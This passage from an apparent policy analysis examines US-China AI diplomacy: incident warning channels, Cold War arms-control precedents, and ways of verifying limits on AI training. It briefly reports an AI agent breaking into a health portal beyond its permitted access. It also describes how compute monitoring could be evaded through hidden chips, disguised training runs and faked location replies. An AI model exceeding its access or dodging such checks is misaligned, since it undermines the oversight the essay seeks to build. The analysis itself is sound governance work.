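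Xi's consistency does not prove that he is more worried. A country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down, so a Chinese president who cared only about catching up would also call for caution. Xi has not said publicly that superintelligence might escape human control, although his demand to keep AI under control suggests he has thought about it. We can learn more from what each government requires of its own companies, because it gives something up by imposing those rules.

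### Rules for developers at home

Chinese companies need government approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. Officials test the chatbot first, mostly for what it says, especially about politics. Chinese official documents also address more extreme dangers. A national framework for AI safety, revised in September 2025, warns that AI might escape human control and that people might misuse it to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but following the framework is voluntary.

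Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reported in *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) that Chinese research on the safety of frontier models had more than doubled in a year. Concordia and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a legally non-binding framework that sets out which results in tests for hacking, biological misuse and loss of control should make developers stop.

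On 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, British and American testers found that the model's safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking. The release went ahead. Beijing would probably have intervened if it had feared misuse as much as it fears political dissent. The limits on K3.1 Pro three months later may mean that somebody in the company or the government had become more worried.

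The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety, but the federal government tests models through CAISI, so at least some of its officials take the dangers more seriously than Trump's posts suggest. The binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans, protects employees who report dangers, and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

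These laws are mild. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the laws survive, they will give American officials regular information about serious incidents, which Washington needs before it can warn Beijing of one. But a warning meant to prevent retaliation would have to arrive much sooner than 15 days, or even 72 hours, after the event.

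## What talks between rivals have achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Within a year the American and Soviet governments had set up a faster line. They also tried to agree on much more than how to warn each other, and the results help show what the United States and China could gain from talking about AI.

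### Six Cold War cases

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while its rival was still armed, while the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm without being able to check anything. Neither country was willing to take the first step, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

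The hotline of 1963 was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and operators tested it every hour. It proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*. American aircraft took off towards the ship, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Johnson gave up nothing by sending that message, though nobody knows how Soviet commanders would have reacted without it.

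American and Soviet naval crews shadowed and buzzed each other throughout the 1960s, and their ships occasionally collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, each navy promised to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks on the other's ships. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country had or where they sailed. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended much other cooperation.

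In 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the world eradicate smallpox. Donald Henderson, an American doctor, led the World Health Organization's main campaign from 1967. The Soviet Union donated huge amounts of vaccine, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Neither country was entirely safe while the virus circulated anywhere, so each gained from what the other contributed.

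The first limits on nuclear weapons covered what each side could observe from outside. The test ban of 1963 stopped explosions in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, because the two governments could not agree on inspections. The SALT I agreements of 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit warheads, which satellites could not. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile, and their combined stock of long-range warheads roughly doubled within a decade.

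Also in 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no inspectors. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 exposed the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The Soviet military had also developed smallpox as a weapon while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate the disease.

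### What the successes had in common

The agreements that worked did little harm to a government that complied while the other side cheated. If Moscow had ignored the hotline, Washington would have lost only the cost of running it. A captain who kept a safe distance from the other side's ships could close in again the next day if they did not do the same. Each side could also detect cheating quickly, from an unanswered message, a destroyer cutting across a ship's bow or a new silo in a photograph. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither advantage. A country that honoured it gave up a whole class of weapons, and its rival could hide a breach for well over a decade.

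Regular contact also helped. Operators exchanged test messages every hour and naval officers met every year, so keeping in touch did not require a new political decision each time relations soured.

The arms limits also had to wait until the two sides were roughly equal. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and SALT I came after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. A country that is behind has little reason to accept limits that keep it there. Roussel and colleagues get a similar result in their model of an AI race, where the laggard is harder to bring into a pause than the leader. If this holds for AI, limits may become easier to agree on as China catches up, and Americans who hope to bargain from a long lead may struggle to get them.

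These famous cases are not a representative sample, and none of the successes did much to slow the arms race. Still, they suggest that the US and China could readily set up a warning line for AI but would find it much harder to agree not to build superintelligence.

### AI diplomacy from Geneva to Beijing

The US and China held their first official meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed its risks and how to govern it. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. No second round took place before Biden left office, so Sun overstates the result in saying that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments.

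That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun considers this a clear red line. It was also an easy promise to make, because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still be making the decision, but based on a false warning.

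Sun would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and would extend it to other powerful weapons. Britain and France already made a similar promise jointly with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the important addition.

After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, both sides said they would keep working together on AI, but their Beijing summit in May 2026 produced little on the subject. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the new Board of Trade seemed designed for goods that were easier to negotiate and left AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room". A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Both readings are defensible, because the leaders settled nothing about AI but their trade negotiators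 took it up four months later.

### The September agreement

On 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks did not cover chip controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

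The Chinese side said much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained one sentence on AI and did not mention the American proposal. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Earlier in the month, the two governments had sounded as if they might not talk. When Amodei and other company leaders called for tighter regulation of frontier AI, Trump dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings a scare tactic to help the United States. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes these reactions and quotes the texts the two governments published at the end of Xi's visit.

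| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Since the White House uses its term for AI in general, the two terms probably refer to the same technology. The difference could still cause trouble if an official argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

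The two governments disagree much more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Four weeks later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). A warning line suits both positions because it can be a first step towards common rules or a substitute for them. An exchange on test methods would be more contentious because China could treat a shared method as the start of a global standard.

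CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that the two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### What happened in November

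The Chinese side had a fairly detailed agenda for the next round. People involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to turn to specifics in November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that they agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. It also called for more countries to have a say.

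On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected an exchange of test methods, but China's public summary of the plans did not list one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met, the governments still had not announced a date for the round of talks.

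By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Xinhua's report from Shenzhen mentioned no meeting of officials on AI. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for November. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, the governments have published no definition of an incident, no shared test method and no opening date for the warning line.

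The only new commitment reported from Shenzhen concerns the military. On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it, although in 2024 both governments reported what their leaders had agreed. Neither side has explained how the commitment would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

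Bessent described the commitment in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in major operations. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human involvement would break the first rule but probably not the second.

### What the incident channel lacks

According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify which incidents would justify a warning, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kinds of notification the two sides would give each other.

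The two governments may have different thresholds for warning each other. The American proposal covered national security events, while Yuyuan Tantian wrote about models that escape or go out of control. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal and reached unpublished parts of a statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient's records. If the agent had entered a similar Chinese system, this would plausibly have counted as a loss of control but perhaps not as a national security event, so Beijing might have expected a warning that Washington saw no reason to send.

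The missing details matter less than they seem to in one respect, since the 1963 hotline had no list of qualifying incidents either. The leaders decided when to use it. But a president usually knows when his own aircraft have taken off, while an AI accident may begin on a company's servers. Officials can't report it until the company notices it and tells them.

A better model might be the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. For AI, the equivalent duty would be to shut down the system or help the other country remove it. In return, the other government could promise to wait a fixed time before retaliating, unless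 the damage was still spreading.

Such duties would also make a warning easier to believe. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose Washington would always send a warning after an accident, but would also send a false one to disguise 40% of attacks. A warning would then raise the officials' estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 71%. If Washington also had to help shut the agent down, it might send a false warning in only 10% of attacks, and a warning would then raise the estimate to 91%.

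The channel could also make an unnoticed accident look more like an attack, unless companies had to tell their own government about accidents within hours. If Washington learned of only half of all accidents in time, and still disguised 10% of attacks as accidents, the absence of a warning would lower the probability that an incident was an accident from 50% to 36%. Without a channel, the probability would stay at 50%.

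EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks the two countries need shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests they start by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### Whether Beijing would answer

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one. The two ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008, so a lack of equipment did not prevent the call.

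The balloon was a good case for an incident channel. China maintained that it was a civilian airship blown off course. If that was true, a prompt warning as it approached Alaska might have prevented much of the crisis, though a channel would not have helped much if China was lying.

American officials tend to think a crisis line is most necessary when relations are bad. China has more often treated military contact as a benefit of good relations, to be withdrawn in protest. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including regular meetings on safety at sea. The Soviet navy had kept up similar meetings through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Chinese officials have also argued that the best way to avoid dangerous encounters is for American ships and aircraft to stay away from China's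 coast. On that view, a crisis line makes it easier for the United States to keep taking risks there.

Beijing may see AI differently, since for now China would often be the country receiving the warning, and by refusing it would lose information it needed. A harder test would be whether Beijing would report a Chinese accident.

In September 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, and agreed to set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. Chinese hacking of American companies for commercial gain fell for a time, though the decline seems to have begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and the regular talks had lapsed.

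The AI talks could lapse in the same way, because trade negotiators have led them so far. This has helped, because Bessent and He meet often and have reached agreements before. But if the trade truce breaks down in January, the negotiators who are supposed to be building the AI channel will be busy with a tariff dispute. The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted partly because naval officers ran it and had a direct interest in avoiding collisions. An AI channel would be less likely to lapse if technical staff ran it and tested it every day, so that answering it would not be a diplomatic concession.

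### Unofficial talks among scientists

Private talks can go on when official ones stop. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences. Their best claim to influence is on missile defence, where American participants argued that a shield would only lead the other side to build more missiles to overcome it. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it angrily. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists some of the credit. The enormous cost of a shield that might not work was probably also a reason.

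The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the leading computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Neither government has made that rule binding on its developers.

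Brookings and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Participants were discussing limits on military AI years before Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. The US government had already adopted the same principle for its own nuclear forces by 2022, so the talks may not have led to the statement. They may have had more influence on the Chinese government, which had said less on the subject. Chinese participants have included Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, who could carry ideas to serving officials. That access makes such talks more useful, though people so close to the government may be less free to disagree with it.

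Sun wants scholars and retired officers to do the early work on questions that officials find too sensitive, such as which weapons besides nuclear ones should always stay under human control. The same approach could help define an AI incident. Scientists could take accidents that companies have made public, ask each side separately which ones deserved a warning, and compare the answers. The governments would then learn where they disagree before another accident happens, without anyone having to reveal secrets.

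American states might also help. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly but that California could go first and build trust. California already requires developers to report serious incidents, so its officials will have practical experience to share. But under the US Constitution, a state needs Congress's consent to make a binding agreement with a foreign government, and only the federal government can promise China how the American armed forces would respond to a warning.

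## Whether an AI agreement could be checked and enforced

Two governments can run a warning line without inspecting each other's laboratories, but a mutual limit on AI training would not last long without such inspections.

### What each degree of cooperation would need

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged which kinds of agreement distrustful governments could check now and which they could check after five years of serious work. The table applies those judgments to the five degrees of cooperation.

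| Degree of cooperation | What each side would want to check | Possible now? | After five years' work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Nothing | Not needed | Not needed |
| Warning of incidents | That the other side is not hiding a serious accident | No | Perhaps |
| Sharing test methods | That the methods are genuine and the other side does not misuse them | Yes, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
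| Mutual limits on development | What every large group of AI chips is computing, and that none is hidden | No | Yes, for data centres |
| Joint development | That partners contribute what they promised and use the results as agreed | Yes | Yes |

A warning line between the US and China is worth having even without verification. If they developed AI jointly, staff from both countries would work in the same laboratory, but that would not rule out a secret laboratory in either country.

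Weapons would be the hardest part of an agreement to check. Harack and colleagues expect that checks on AI-enabled weapons would be very limited now and still limited in five years, partly because armies do not want rivals examining their software. The promise Bessent reported from Shenzhen, to involve a human in any major military operation, is therefore one of the hardest to verify.

Limits on training are more promising because training frontier AI takes a great many specialised chips, which only a few companies make, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the best things to check. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm both that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that no large undeclared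 ones exist.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival would learn | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Data centres of about 10 megawatts (MW) and above | Little that it cannot see already | Yes |
| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | How much power other sites use, perhaps including military ones | Yes, if utilities cooperate |
| Chip registers | New chips that fail to arrive where they should | How much computing power the country has, and where | Partly |
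| Inspection of data centres | Extra chips and forbidden work on the site | Layout, equipment and weak points in security | Yes, if governments admit inspectors |
| Devices that record computing | Training that differs from what the owner declared | Ideally, only whether the country complied | No, months to several years away |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that an employee knows about | Whatever else the employee knows | Yes |

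### The size of a secret training run

Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would ban training a model with more than 10^27 operations. A country that wanted to secretly train a model with 10^27 operations in 100 days would need about 1.16 × 10^20 operations a second. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so the run would take about 290,000 chips of that speed. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 400 MW.

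If algorithms become ten times more efficient, training the same model takes a tenth of the operations, and so a tenth of the chips and power. A patient government could also manage with a tenth of the chips and power by spreading the training over 1,000 days instead of 100.

| Operations in 100 days | Chips | Power | How easy the site would be to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW | Very hard |
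| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | Hard, but possible with careful concealment |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | Fairly easy, since the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | Easy, since the chips fit in three shipping containers |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites research estimating that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that pace, a run that needs 400 MW today would need 40 MW in about two years and less than 10 MW in about three and a half. The estimate dates from 2024, and AI may have sped up the research behind these reductions since then.

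### Finding the chips

A 10 MW data centre holds roughly 10,000 H100s and usually has cooling towers, which stand out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because cold stores and cryptocurrency mines use power day and night too. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all.

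Registers should work well for new chips, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei. Existing chips are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, more than three times the number needed for the largest run in the table. The estimate that smugglers have brought up to a million restricted chips into China suggests that concern about untraced chips is justified.

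American officials have already tried tracking chips in secret. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* describes trackers in packaging and inside servers, and Chinese resellers who search for them. A trusted computer could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would show which country the chip is in, but not which building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply from another machine.

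### Checking what known chips compute

A government could let a rival check a training run without handing over the model. Harack and colleagues describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. While the chips run, a device on the network cables turns the data passing through into a short fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from it to the data.
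2. The developer keeps the data, and the inspectors keep the fingerprints.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random. The developer sends the data for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
4. Computers there check the data against the fingerprints, repeat the calculation and report only whether it followed the rules.

Inspectors would not need to repeat much of the run. If a developer disguised 5% of it and inspectors tested 60 stretches at random, they would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one disguised stretch. Recognising it would still be difficult if the developer had designed the forbidden code to look harmless. Power meters would provide a second check, because chips that use more electricity than the declared work requires are probably doing something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring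 every cable that leaves a data centre, to make it harder to smuggle out a model trained there in secret.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated work, though a whole system would take a few years. Recording features built into the chips would provide more complete information. But Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's chips and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Replacing the old chips with new ones would also take years. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around both kinds of device until there has been much more research and testing.

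Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments could start checking and enforcing an AI agreement now. Each could station inspectors inside the other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do research without human direction.

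Full inspection would expose nearly all of a company's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can steal those secrets anyway. But if American officials thought the secrets were already lost, they would not be working so hard to keep Chinese companies from copying American models. The United States also has more to lose from openness because it is currently ahead. Full inspection is probably realistic only if both governments come to fear an accident more than they fear each other.

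Employees can reveal hidden sites as well as forbidden work. If each of 500 people on a secret project had a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them did. With 50 people, the chance falls to 22%. Even the first figure may be too high, because the Soviet biological weapons programme had a far larger staff and stayed secret for years. A state that controls its citizens' travel and communications can make speaking out very dangerous.

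Even a complete record of a model's training would not show whether the model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no equivalent yet. The number of operations used in training is a rough substitute, and it becomes less reliable each year as algorithms improve.

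It is also unclear who would do the checking. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has an institution with clear authority over testing frontier models. The American think tank IFP recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. That would take few resources and shorten the wait if the two governments later wanted limits.

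### Two designs for a full agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California have written a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

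The threshold is very low. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also want to restrict research on better algorithms, which would otherwise soon make the limit on chips much less effective. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblowers could help to enforce the restriction. These methods become less reliable as AI systems do more of the research.

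They concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, delay useful inventions and create powers a government could abuse. They think the danger of extinction justifies these drawbacks. They also describe a version that starts with small steps to build confidence, because neither government currently agrees.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a looser agreement called Plan A. The two countries keep developing AI, but only in data centres that both can audit, and they raise the limit on its capability together. In 2035 they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and they wait until 2040 to build superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters expect the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare, and estimate that governments could trace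 98.5% of existing chips.

How much the remaining 1.5% matters depends on which total it refers to. If it is 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, that is about 300,000, enough for the 10^27 run in under 100 days. If it is 1.5% of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China, that is about 17,000, and the same run would take nearly five years. The forecasters give a covert project less than a 10% chance of success in their scenario, but they write in *Additional research for Plan A* that team members had different intuitions and that they remain substantially uncertain.

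A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign an agreement just to slow the United States down, and run a covert project as well. But the agreement would slow China's declared laboratories too, so this makes sense only if China cares much more about the gap between the two countries than about its own progress.

One critic of Plan A thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The critic wants to restrict the spread of new research ideas and to place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories so that each side can check the other. A second reader replied that both governments would then learn of the algorithm and could run it in secret. The forecasters say Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow progress in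 algorithms.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines a different weakness. Even if both countries stop improving their models, they may keep installing chips for ordinary use, which would let either country advance faster if it started to cheat. In Gan's main example, the follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After a two-year pause in which computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need only 5.7 months.

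The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but none comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A. Capping chip production would slow the process Gan describes, but it would also mean giving up some of the ordinary benefits of AI.

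### Penalties for cheating

Scher and colleagues propose responding to violations with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort with action to disrupt the offender's AI projects. The United States and China together could probably force most other countries to comply, but it is much less clear who would punish either of them. The main penalty would be that the other resumed its own AI development, which would deter a country only if it expected to be caught before it had gained much.

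Trade could provide a milder penalty, but the United States has already used much of its leverage. It cannot threaten to withhold its best chips from China while it refuses to sell them. If it sold some for use in monitored data centres, it could threaten to stop the sales, and inspectors could begin their checks at those sites. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use chips could replace some of the sweeping export bans. China could likewise make its rare-earth exports conditional on American compliance. Both threats will weaken as each country develops its own supplies.

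NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent enforcement, so new rules on AI would mainly hold back the United States. This is a good argument against granting benefits in return for promises alone. It is weaker against a gradual exchange in which each small shipment of chips follows a successful inspection. The agreement could also treat refusing to admit inspectors as a violation in itself, so that a country could not escape punishment by hiding the evidence.

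Countries also need a lawful way to withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months could be as long as the American lead in AI, but if inspectors stayed until the notice period ended, neither side could secretly use that time to get ahead.

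### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence that could dominate it. Each side would threaten to disable the other's project, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems designed their successors without human direction.

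AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that governments may not see enough to use such a threat wisely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has crossed the line, and that spies raise the alarm 90% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has crossed the line is only 32%, so about two in three attacks prompted by an alarm would hit a country that hadn't. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, that chance would rise to 83%.

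Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes verification. They are right about the race, but their reply also means that sabotage can't replace inspection, because threatening sabotage is safe only when each side can see what the other is doing.

Timing is another problem. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the scheme assumes a stage of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks AI that improves itself might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that with better information governments could set earlier triggers.

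Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined government, since it would lose its project whether it gave up or was attacked. Suppose the government values success at 100 and giving up at zero, and loses 10 by trying. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is below 90%. If an attack also brought sanctions that set the government back another 40, a chance above about 64% would deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even when it fails to deter, because a country that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research.

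However, that protection could undermine the agreement, because a government that expects an attack has good reason to disperse and hide its chips, which makes them harder to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to leave their projects exposed so that each side remains vulnerable. But a government would need a good deal of trust to show a rival where to strike, and the threat of sabotage was supposed to work without trust.

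Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argue, in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that sabotage differs from a nuclear strike because the victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say this uncertainty does not matter, because sabotage is meant to stop a project, not to punish anyone. The uncertainty would still matter if the victim retaliated against the wrong country.
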